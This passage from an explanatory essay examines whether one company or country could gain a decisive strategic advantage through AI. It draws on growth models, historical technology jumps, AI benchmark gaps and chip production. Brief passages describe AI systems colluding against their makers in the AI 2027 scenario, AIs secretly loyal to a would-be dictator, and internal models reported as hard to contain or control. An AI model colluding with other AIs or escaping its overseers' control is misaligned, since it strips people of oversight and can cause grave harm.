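The same notes include a reply to Bostrom by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who argued that new technologies normally spread because an inventor gains more by selling an invention than by hiding it. A team with a $1 billion budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world, which he considered conceivable but unlikely. He added that even this would give the team only a modest share of world output, and that a team 1,000 times as productive would still be smaller than the world's armed forces.

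But the jump a project needs depends on its size. A project that spends $100 billion needs only a hundredfold jump to match Christiano's $10 trillion, so his objection weakens as AI companies grow.

Another reader objected that a project does not have to outproduce everyone else, since it could steal what others make or concentrate on defeating their armies. Christiano thought it more likely that governments would seize the property of such a dominant company. But he agreed that very fast changes in ability would probably give one project a decisive advantage, especially if the changes took most of the world by surprise.

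In a 2018 definition quoted by AI Impacts, Christiano called a takeoff slow if world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growing by 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff would be much faster than the world economy's normal growth of about 3%. Christiano expected weaker AI systems to transform the world before the most powerful ones arrive, so that the leader would face rivals with good AI of their own. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

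Continuous progress can also be very fast. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes a model by Tom Davidson in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years. Significantly superhuman AI follows within another year. The article compares this to Mount Everest, whose slope is continuous but steep. Growth in world output may also be a late warning, because an AI could become impossible to stop while its owners are still testing it, before it has made anybody much richer.

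In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that one project could win even if many are improving steadily. He imagined something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. If a 30-year lead in technology once let a country dominate its neighbours, the same advantage would take three years to build up at ten times the speed, and less than four months at a hundred times. He thought a project could keep such a lead partly by hoarding its discoveries, as long as leaks did not speed up as much as research.

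The value of a lead depends partly on whether followers can copy faster as research speeds up. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence* puts American AI companies seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If research becomes ten times as fast but a follower still needs seven months to steal or copy each advance, that lead is worth nearly six years of progress at the old speed. If the follower uses AI to copy ten times as fast too, the lead shrinks to three weeks, which is still worth seven months of progress at the old speed. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories have stayed close partly by extracting innovations from American companies' models on a large scale, and better AI could well speed up such copying.

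Within a few months, Kokotajlo decided that one of his key arguments had an important flaw. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he recommended leaving the essay out of a review of the best posts of 2019 and offered an improved version of the argument.

By 2019, Drexler had moved far from the idea of a single winner, such as the leading force he described in 1986. He now described advanced AI as many separate services, each made for a limited task, with the work of improving AI also spread among them. In his account, no single system would take off on its own and leave the rest behind. But one company or government could still own most of the services, or the chips they run on, and deny them to everyone else.

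### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might win without attacking anyone. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson considers what happens once AI and robots can do all the work. A country can then turn its output into more workers, who produce more output. He expects growth to keep speeding up as a result (though he notes that most economists do not), and describes it with the formula

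Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is a country's output at the start, and *k* is the same for every country. The bigger an economy is, the faster it grows. If two groups of countries start with 60% and 40% of world output and do not trade with each other or copy each other's technology, the results are:

| Larger group's output | Smaller group's output | Larger group's share of the world |
|---|---|---|
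| As at the start | As at the start | 60% |
| 2 times | 1.5 times | 67% |
| 10 times | 2.5 times | 86% |
| 100 times | 2.9 times | 98% |

The smaller group never gets poorer. Its output nearly triples, while its share of the world falls from 40% to 2%.

If countries trade, the size of the trading bloc matters more than the size of any one member. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the rest of the world could outgrow it by trading together. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc must start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. He thinks AI could take the United States past half, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. A similar rise would put the American share at about 70%. (A share of a quarter can't grow eightfold, but if the ratio of American output to everyone else's does, it goes from 1:3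 to 8:3, which is a share of 73%.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

No country makes everything it needs, as Hanson argued in 2001. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third. If the American share of world output was already above half, it could stay there, and an economy that doubles at least once a year would soon recover. He thinks America could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms.

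He finds copying a stronger objection. China and Japan grew quickly in the twentieth century by adopting technology that others had invented, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 built on training methods from American companies. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. An American AI company could make a lot of money by showing German workers how to build better robots in German factories, but the robots would then be in Germany. To stay ahead, the United States would have to ban many of its companies' most profitable sales. Davidson thinks the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest of the world if it made a large, well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading, but he does not know whether it would make that effort.

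A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that secrets would be much easier to keep once AIs do the research, because no human would know enough to leak them. A rival could still buy a robot and take it apart, however. The commenter also thinks even a small nation could outgrow everyone else with a head start of years, or maybe months, if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade.

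The winning coalition could also split, as Bostrom's plotters feared. If 51 countries can outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology might hold the winners together, and a single country's government could forbid part of the country from breaking away.

Claiming resources in space could make a temporary lead permanent, since only about a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that produced 90% of world output would eventually run out of new technology to discover, and other countries would catch up technologically. But if it had already claimed most of the solar system, they would have too few resources left to match its output.

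Davidson also did the calculation for one company with a monopoly on the best AI, supposing that it acquires $1 trillion worth of machines and buildings and has nine months before a rival appears. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion worth. If the company's stock doubles every month, it ends up with $512 trillion. But if it doubles once a year, the rate Davidson expects initially, the company would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months and would need more than eight years to pass the rest of the world, even if nobody else built anything. Davidson originally bet against monthly doubling, but later added that it seemed more plausible if the AI had already greatly improved its own software.

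Sytsma (2026) tested similar ideas in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, written for RAND, an American research organization that studies security and public policy. In his model of two competing economies, the country with better AI uses it more widely. Wider use helps developers improve the AI, and the profits pay for more chips and factories. Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with very different assumptions. In some, the follower caught up as technology spread, while in others even a modest lead grew until the leader dominated, sometimes without any AI improving itself. A post about the same work, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, suggests that China might therefore gain an advantage through large-scale use and construction without having the best models.

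The simulations can't show which outcome is more likely, because nobody knows the right input values. Sytsma also assumed that AI can fully replace human workers and that it stays under control. In the simulations, a follower could do much more to change the outcome while the gap was still small, and this result may be more useful to governments than any forecast.

### Taking over from inside

Davidson's route depends on a government that can make its own companies give up profits. He suggests that a small group might be able to force companies to do this if it had used AI to seize power at home. One of the main questions he now works on is whether a few people could use AI to take over a country, or even the world.

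In an April 2025 report, Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warned that the head of an AI company, a head of state or a military official could create an AI workforce loyal to one person. The loyalty might be hard to detect, and the AIs might control robots and drones. Dictators normally need soldiers and officials who are willing to obey, and Bostrom's plotters had to worry about sixty colleagues, but a dictator with loyal AIs would need far fewer people. The dictator also wouldn't need a lead over the whole world. Being stronger than the country's own army and police would be enough to take control of the country and its existing economic and military power.

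*AI 2027* is a widely read 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo directs. A fictional American company uses AI to automate its research, while a Chinese competitor stays only months behind. In one ending, the American and Chinese AIs make a deal with each other at the expense of people in both countries. The American lead over China matters much less there than the AIs' lead over their makers. This is only a story, but it is a useful warning against assuming that the owner of the most advanced AI will benefit from its success.

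### Nuclear weapons and the wonder weapon

Some writers expect AI to make ordinary armies useless within a few years. *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, predicts robot factories that produce millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. It concludes that "pre-superintelligence militaries would become hopelessly outclassed".

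In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) told a US Senate subcommittee that advanced AI might produce a "decisive wonder weapon". His example was an exceptional ability to find and exploit weaknesses in an enemy's computer systems.

These arguments require more than an advantage in drones. Shulman (2011) pointed out that a state slightly behind in drone warfare can still defend itself with older weapons, including nuclear ones. He thought an intelligence explosion would affect military power mainly by drastically speeding up the development of new capabilities.

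In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, RAND, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon doubts that even this would be enough. An attacker once had to defeat a country's army before it could destroy the country's cities. With nuclear weapons it doesn't, so even a weak country can threaten a strong one. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon argues that AI would not change this, no matter how rich it made the side in the lead.

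To disarm a nuclear state, the leader would have to get a huge number of things right the first time, without a realistic rehearsal. The defender could disconnect its command systems from outside networks, build decoys and choose its moves by tossing a coin, so that no AI could predict them. Even if the leader had perfect missile defences, the defender could smuggle small nuclear bombs into the leader's country along with illegal drugs. New weapons also require factories, training and thousands of decisions by people who disagree with each other.

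Fearon complains that the debate becomes pointless if people can credit AI with any ability that physics allows. But he writes that he is not sure what anyone could do if an AI could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders. His argument is also most convincing for a lead of months. A leading side with a hundred times the industry of everyone else might have decades to build shelters and interceptors and to search for hidden bombs.

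Nuclear weapons also protect a country better from invasion than from being outgrown. North Korea is fairly safe, but it is poor and has little influence abroad. A leader that had 99% of world output but faced a few nuclear-armed holdouts would not have complete world domination in Bostrom's sense. It could still control nearly everything outside the holdouts' borders, including most of space.

Fearon also assumes that the attacker wants to keep its cities. Drexler's leading force and any government would, but an AI with its own goals might care only about its computers, which it could keep far from any city. Fearon says that he has no considered views on AIs that threaten security on their own, so his chapter does not address much of Bostrom's scenario.

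Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume, points out that governments will act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true. Even if nobody can build a weapon that disarms a nuclear power, a government that thinks its rival is about to have one may attack first. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Kreps and colleagues disagree with one another about how to reduce this danger. Sarah Kreps thinks the worst time is the uncertain period before advanced AI arrives, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks racing makes companies and governments cut corners on safety. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting advantage is driving countries towards an all-out race, which carries serious risks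 for the United States even if it is ahead.

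## How large jumps and leads have been in practice

Racing for an overwhelming advantage makes sense only if somebody can get far ahead and stay there long enough to use the lead. Past technologies give some evidence about how often this happens. Nanotechnology now has a forty-year record, and AI companies improve their products so quickly that researchers measure the gaps between them in days.

### Jumps measured in years

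For AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, extended until 2020), Katja Grace and her colleagues searched the history of technology for sudden jumps. They measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a machine scored 600 units five years ago, and scores had been rising by 2 units per year. If a new machine scores 800, that is 100 years of progress in 5 years, so the jump is 95 years. They counted jumps of more than 10 years and classed those of 100 years or more as large. They called a jump robust if they judged by eye that the earlier trend was clear enough for the jump to stand out.

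They examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, including ship sizes, bridges, book production and superconductors:

| Kind of jump | Jumps found | Trends with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10 years | 88 | 20 of 38 |
| Large | 39 | 15 of 38 |
| Robust | 20 | 16 of 38 |
| Large and robust | 14 | 12 of 38 |

Only ten events produced the 14 jumps in the last row, since one event can cause jumps on several measures.

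Almost a third of the trends had a large, robust jump, but the researchers had picked trends where they expected to find one. They describe their result as a loose upper bound for technology in general and warn that the data probably contain many small errors. *A prior for technological discontinuities* gives a lower figure of 4 in 50, based on 12 big jumps among 50 technologies and a guess that a third of them would pass AI Impacts' stricter tests. The author thought even this figure might be too high.

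The number of jumps also depends on the curve fitted to the earlier data. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest ships jumped more than ten years ahead of a linear or exponential trend eleven times, but never did so against a hyperbolic trend, the kind Yudkowsky used in his 1996 calculation of computing power. The *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one. People who already expect AI to accelerate may therefore consider an advance part of the trend when others would call it a jump.

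Two of the trends concern AI, and neither had a jump of even ten years. One was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. The other was the error rate in an image-recognition contest that a program named AlexNet won by a wide margin in 2012, a result that persuaded many researchers to take up neural networks. But the contest had only two years of earlier results for comparison, and ten years is an extreme standard for a fast-moving field. An ability that doubles every four months would have to grow about a billionfold at once to jump ten years ahead, so a jump far too small for AI Impacts to count could still matter a great deal.

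Jumps were much more common in single features of a product than in how well it did its job. The researchers found an average of 4.6 jumps per trend across 16 trends in product features, such as the size of a ship, and 0.3 across six trends closer to a product's main purpose, such as how much cotton a worker could clean in a day. Tall buildings and big ships account for many of the jumps in features, so the difference may be smaller elsewhere. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that the difference arises because people search hard for improvements in whatever they care about most and usually find many small ones. Governments care a great deal about military power as a whole, so it may change more smoothly than the speed or range of any one weapon.

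### What the atomic bomb shows

The atomic bomb is the most dramatic military example. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* compares explosives by the energy they release per kilogram and finds that the Nagasaki bomb was about 7,000 years ahead of the trend. It attributes this to atomic nuclei holding far more energy than chemical bonds.

But the bomb was not clearly a cheaper way to blow things up. These are rough costs, in 2014 dollars, for the explosive power of a ton of TNT:

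| Explosive | Cost |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| One more atomic bomb, 1946 | $16,800 |
| Average atomic bomb, including the cost of the Manhattan Project, 1946 | $111,000 |
| Planned American nuclear weapons, 2013 | $400 |

The figures for ordinary explosives leave out casings, fuses and everything else in a finished bomb, so the true gap in 1946 was probably smaller. Still, the table helps explain why the United States had only 13 nuclear weapons at the end of 1947, even though they were 7,000 years ahead of their time. The large improvement in cost came later, when other countries had nuclear weapons too.

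The American lead over the Soviet Union in nuclear weapons lasted four years, although the jump was equal to 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. A jump gives a lead of the same length only if rivals stay on the old trend, and Soviet engineers could copy the new idea instead of continuing to improve TNT. The first intercontinental missile was about 500 years ahead of the trend in the speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic, yet Bostrom's table of Cold War technologies puts the American and Soviet missiles only four months apart. The Paris Gun of 1918 and the V-2 rocket of 1942 gave Germany jumps of 227 and 120 years in the height that a man-made object could reach, but Germany lost both world wars.

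These weapons were all products, whereas an assembler or a self-improving AI would change how people make everything else. A closer precedent might be an invention that sped up later progress, such as the printing press. Western European book production had been doubling every 104 years, and soon after the press appeared it began doubling every 43. But printers had carried the technology to more than 200 towns by 1500, and no town kept it to itself. None of AI Impacts' cases involves a machine that could copy itself within hours or do its own research, so they can't rule out a decisive lead from such a machine. They do suggest that rivals usually follow a jump much faster than its size would lead one to expect.

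### Nanotechnology without a starting gun

Drexler's scenario begins at a definite moment, when a programmable machine first copies itself. Researchers have instead pursued molecular manufacturing in several different ways, and each group has achieved only part of what an assembler would need.

Even in 2006, nobody knew which approach was best. The National Research Council committee that called for experiments to test Drexler's calculations also concluded that it could not reliably predict the best line of research. It advised the government to fund people who could connect experiments with long-range models. The following year, the Foresight Institute and Battelle, a nonprofit that manages several American national laboratories, published a technology roadmap that Drexler contributed to and that laid out several routes. Some used the sharp tips of scanning-probe microscopes to place atoms,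 and others used DNA and proteins as frameworks to hold smaller parts in position. The roadmap also listed products that the intermediate tools might make, including catalysts, membranes, sensors and solar cells.

Drexler's preference for desktop factories over free-floating assemblers also makes a sharp threshold less likely. A factory's owners could buy the machines it can't yet make, so its closure could rise gradually, with competitors selling products at every stage. In *Radical Abundance* (2013), Drexler argued that chemists and molecular biologists had already made great progress in building with atomic precision, though few people thought of their work as nanotechnology.

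Some of the best-known results show how scattered the abilities are:

| System | What it can build | What controls it | Can it copy itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning tunnelling microscope at IBM, 1989 | Patterns of single atoms on a very cold metal surface | An operator moving a sharp tip | No |
| DNA origami, 2006 | Shapes about 100 nanometres across, which fold by themselves | The sequences of some 200 short DNA strands | No |
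| DNA assembly line at New York University, 2010 | Eight combinations of gold particles | Three stations that can each add a particle or not | No |
| Molecular machine at the University of Manchester, 2013 | A short chain with three amino acids in a set order | The order of the parts along a track | No |
| Living cell | Thousands of different proteins | Genes | Yes |

IBM's microscope comes closest to Drexler's robot arm, but it is billions of times larger than the atoms it moves and handles them one at a time. DNA origami can make trillions of copies of a shape in one test tube because the pieces assemble themselves, which also means nobody can steer a single piece.

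Drexler's 1981 plan began with protein design, the stage where researchers have made the most progress. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to David Baker for designing new proteins and to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for using AI to predict how natural proteins fold. Biologists can now design many proteins that fold as intended. They have not reached the next stage, which is to build protein machines that can grip and position parts under program control.

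No group has built up a long lead in the work toward assemblers. Laboratories in many countries publish their results, in fields ranging from surface physics to drug design. If one of them found the last missing piece of an assembler, its rivals would already have most of the others.

Gradual progress can still lead to an abrupt change. Physicists studied the atomic nucleus in small steps for decades, but a chain reaction sustains itself only when each split nucleus causes at least one more to split. Self-copying machines have a similar threshold at full closure, when they can make all of their own parts. Forty years of scattered progress are good evidence about the approach to that threshold but weak evidence about what would happen after someone crossed it.

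### How quickly AI is improving

METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, measures their progress by time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Using its original tasks, METR (2026) had found that time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

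This is very fast, and it has become faster. But going from one hour to 27 hours took twenty months, which is far from a hard takeoff.

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In January, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for such uncertainty. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. An error that changes every model's horizon by the same factor would not affect the ratio between a leader's horizon and a follower's.

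It is less clear how much the tasks resemble the work that would bring a decisive advantage. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics. In those fields, a computer can check the answers and companies can train models on huge numbers of problems. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

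Naam (2026) poses a more serious challenge in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compares such trends with what OpenAI and Google report about their own internal work. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times longer than the one OpenAI had measured internally and 41 times longer than Google's. OpenAI's measured horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolated. Real research is messier than a test, and a model that does 27-hour test problems may fail at much shorter jobs in a real laboratory. If Naam is right, the leaders are further from automating their research than the chart suggests, and a lead of a few months is worth less.

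### How far behind the others are

There is no clear leader among the top companies. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one index. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place on the index in October 2026, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind. The order changes with the subject. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee found that Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at programming. Bostrom's argument requires one project to be ahead in whatever drives self-improvement, and nobody knows which of these skills that is.

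Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, show roughly how quickly abilities spread. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a closed model first reached an open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. This lag grows every day until somebody releases a better open model, so the gap at launch is a fairer measure. For the five models Raschka singles out, going back to 2024, the gap at launch ranged from 64 to 175 days.

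Other measures give longer gaps. Barry estimates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open model is more than half a year behind in hacking. Ahmed (2026) warns in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind American ones, citing American export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on another's answers). Distillation may also make followers look closer than they are, since a model can learn to match the leader's answers on familiar kinds of questions and still do worse on new ones.

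By the lead-time formula, what these gaps are worth depends on how fast the leaders are improving:

| Gap | Doubling every year | Every 7 months | Every 3.6 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93 days | 1.2 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 | 1.8 to 1 | 8 to 1 |
| 177 days | 1.4 to 1 | 1.8 to 1 | 3.1 to 1 | 56 to 1 |
| 9 months | 1.7 to 1 | 2.4 to 1 | 5.7 to 1 | 512 to 1 |

At today's pace, the leader's time horizon is two to six times as long as a follower's. That is a useful commercial advantage, but a country whose AI can do 30-hour tasks does not dominate one whose AI can do 10-hour tasks. If progress sped up until abilities doubled every month, the same lag in calendar time would produce an enormous gap in ability, which could give the leader a decisive advantage, unless the followers also learned to copy faster.

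### A seven-month jump in hacking

The clearest recent jump came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The company considered the model so good at hacking that it gave access only to selected organizations, to help them secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model can exploit a known weakness in a program. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. In one simulated attack on a computer network, Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed each time. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Britain's AI Security Institute described the model as a step up in a field that was already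 improving rapidly.

An attacker also has to find weaknesses, and the jump in that ability is less certain. At 21 large organizations, recorded serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million worth of computing credits for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much computing. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, widely used software that programmers had already checked with other AI tools.

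It is unclear whether Mythos Preview's lead lasted one month or several. About five weeks after the announcement, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that outside tests suggested GPT-5.5-Cyber, a special version of OpenAI's model, was as powerful as Mythos. Epoch AI later explained that some comparisons between Mythos Preview and the ordinary GPT-5.5 had used an early, weaker version of Mythos, and that many of the tests were too easy to show differences between the best models.

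The seven-month jump was about a seventeenth of the smallest jump that AI Impacts counts, but it still gave one private company a militarily useful ability that its competitors may have lacked for a while. The company could not have conquered anyone with it, because breaking into a computer is only the first step in disabling an army, and defenders were using AI to repair their own software.

### The gap in chips

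China is much further behind in computing power than in models. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied satellite images of Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. They counted the cooling units on the roofs, estimated how much heat these could remove, and used that to calculate how many chips the buildings could power. Their estimate was equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power, and Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to remain far behind it until at least 2028.

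A single site doesn't represent a whole country, since a company can train a model across several sites or use foreign chips. But the gap in production is even wider. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) multiplies the number of chips each company makes by their performance and finds that Huawei produces roughly a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia.

Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that the world's total AI computing capacity grows about 3.3 times per year. At that rate, a factor of 14 equals about 2.2 years of growth and a factor of 25 about 2.7 years. By this rough estimate, China is more than two years behind in chips, but it is only three to nine months behind in models. Copying probably explains part of the difference, as do methods that get more out of each chip.

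The gap in chips could matter more once AI does the research. While people do most of it, a laboratory with fewer chips can make up for some of the shortage with good ideas. With AI doing the research, a company with equally good models and 14 times the computing power can run 14 times as many AI researchers. Even if they don't produce 14 times as much progress, the company with fewer chips would find it much harder to keep up.

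### Models that outsiders cannot test

Most of these comparisons use the dates when companies released or announced their models, which may be long after they built them. If companies wait for different lengths of time, then

real gap = public gap + leader's delay − follower's delay

Suppose a follower appears to be three months behind and releases its models after one month of testing. If the leader holds its models for five months before release, the real gap is seven months. At today's pace, that would raise the ratio of the leader's time horizon to the follower's from 1.8 to 3.8. The leader can also use its private models for research during those months, so a longer delay may speed up its next model.

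There is little public evidence about how large these hidden gaps are. METR examined internal data at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, but the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Kokotajlo's scenario, in which one developer wins during a gradual takeoff, depends on a leader hoarding its discoveries, and Anthropic, a leader in AI, was openly doing this to some extent.

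In what remained of the report, METR concluded that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at the public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise the same pace as before. Including the internal models makes a lasting acceleration look much more likely. One pseudonymous reader, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, thought that a jump followed by a smaller acceleration would also fit METR's chart quite well. dprkay read two of the internal models as only about three weeks ahead of public models from the same dates.

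That would be a small gap, but it concerns only two models and one company. In late November 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than any they had released, and that these models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Outsiders cannot yet tell how many months ahead these models are. A government trying to estimate a rival's lead faces the same problem the CIA did with the Soviet bomb in 1949. If a company cannot control its best model, it cannot safely use the model's lead over everyone else.

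## What leaders and rivals have been advised to do

In chapter 12 of *Engines of Creation*, Drexler advised the democracies to win the race for assemblers and AI, because he did not believe anyone could stop it. He considered several ways of stopping it and rejected them all.

### Drexler's advice to the leading force

Drexler argued that if some scientists refuse to do the research, others will do it, and that if citizens of a democracy get it banned, they leave the lead to "a more repressive state". He saw a case for one country giving up its nuclear weapons, because nobody can use them directly to occupy territory or rule people. He thought this case did not extend to assemblers or AI, because an aggressor could use them to conquer "even a nation of Gandhis".

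He thought a worldwide ban was more promising but still almost impossible. Nuclear weapons require rare isotopes, so a treaty can define what it forbids, and inspectors can look for large facilities. Biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small steps, and ordinary computing leads to AI in the same way. Each step is useful in itself, so negotiators would have no obvious place to draw the line. Inspectors also couldn't find microscopic replicators, or a program in somebody's basement. A country that tried to impose a ban by force would have to occupy nuclear-armed states, watch the whole world forever and resist building the machines itself.

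Drexler therefore argued that the democracies had to stay ahead, with a lead "comfortable enough for us to proceed with caution", because a country that feared losing might panic. The leader would then gain time by keeping the details of the first assembler secret, and perhaps by destroying the records of the protein machines used to build it. It would share the technology only in restricted forms. Limited assemblers would make approved products, and people would run experiments in sealed laboratories no wider than a hair, which would burn their contents if anyone broke in. Drexler expected these measures only to delay independent development. Stopping it indefinitely would take totalitarian policing, which he considered about as dangerous as the replicators.

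The leader would use this time to build "active shields", automated defences that hunt dangerous replicators much as white blood cells hunt germs. Drexler pointed out that living things have defended themselves against molecular invaders for a billion years, though he admitted that these defences often fail. If the leader had already stopped rival powers from catching up, the shields would only have to handle what somebody could build in secret, rather than what the industry of half a continent could produce.

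Drexler also told the leader to look as harmless as possible. He advised it to leave other governments in control of their own territory, keep its institutions open and invite the Soviet Union to take part, since even a refused invitation would reassure the Soviets a little. He noted that verifying an arms-control treaty on these technologies would require each side's experts to inspect the other's laboratories constantly, which would involve about as much contact as full cooperation.

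This advice is hard to reconcile with his expectation that the leader would keep its opponents from catching up. A Soviet planner who read the book would have learned that the democracies meant to respect his country's borders but would probably never let it have assemblers. That would be a good reason to start a secret programme or to attack early. In his paper in the Foresight Institute's archive, Gubrud argued that the world would ultimately need an integrated international security system.

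### Why a democracy should be first

In his 1995 book *Nano*, quoted in Anissimov's *First-Stage Nanoproducts and Nanoweaponry*, the science writer Ed Regis wrote that Drexler reasoned as follows. If someone was going to develop nanotechnology with or without his help, it was crucial that America or another free democracy do it first and so become the world's dominant power. Regis added that the work might not need anything like the Manhattan Project, because a few extremely smart people with a laboratory and lots of luck might succeed, perhaps even in a small monarchy.

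The argument depends on whether somebody else would have built assemblers. Anissimov expected people to know enough to build a desktop nanofactory by 2020, and possibly as early as 2010. Nanofactories still do not exist, but a government that believed this forecast might have started a crash programme to build one, and others would probably have followed. But Drexler had good reason to distrust the Soviet Union. In 1986 it was running a huge secret biological weapons programme, although it had joined a treaty that banned such weapons.

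If a small team could make the breakthrough, no amount of government spending could guarantee that a democracy would be first. The winner would also have to watch small laboratories everywhere. Anissimov accepted that this would require a strong government. He wanted a central authority to approve every product design and enforce global rules, and wrote that people would have to give up "the libertarian dream of minimalist government". By his figures, a nanofactory that copies itself in 15 hours could become 200 million nanofactories in about 18 days, which would leave little time to set up such an authority after the breakthrough.

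### Using the first AI to stop the others

Bostrom hoped that a good singleton could end arms races, but he warned that people might be unable to escape a bad one. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) suggest keeping the option of a singleton open as part of what they call "conditional stabilization". If states would otherwise fail to cooperate and bring about a catastrophe, somebody should be able to prevent it in time, perhaps by forming a singleton or by watching everyone closely. One of their examples is a doomsday device that is cheap and easy to build once invented. They write that preparing for such cases could mean preferring a path that gives some actor a decisive strategic advantage, to use only if necessary.

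However, the actor with the advantage would probably also decide when it was necessary, and a government that wants to rule the world can easily conclude that cooperation has failed. Bostrom and his co-authors would also like the winner to share the wealth and power. Nobody yet knows who will build advanced AI first, and most people would rather be sure of a small share than gamble on a large one, so most would benefit from an early agreement to share. If the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, 5% of it could give everyone $40,000 a year.

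Yudkowsky's version is the "pivotal act", in which the first group with an AI it can control takes a single large action that prevents anyone else from destroying the world with a different AI. His usual example is an AI that builds nanomachines to melt all the world's graphics processors, the chips on which most AI runs. He says he wouldn't choose that act, and uses it to show roughly how much power the group would need. The example closely resembles the last step of the assembler scenario, including the use of molecular machines. But Yudkowsky worries less about a rival gaining power than about a careless latecomer killing everyone.

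One safe project does little good if many dangerous ones follow. If twenty more groups build such an AI and each has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that all twenty avoid causing one is 36%.

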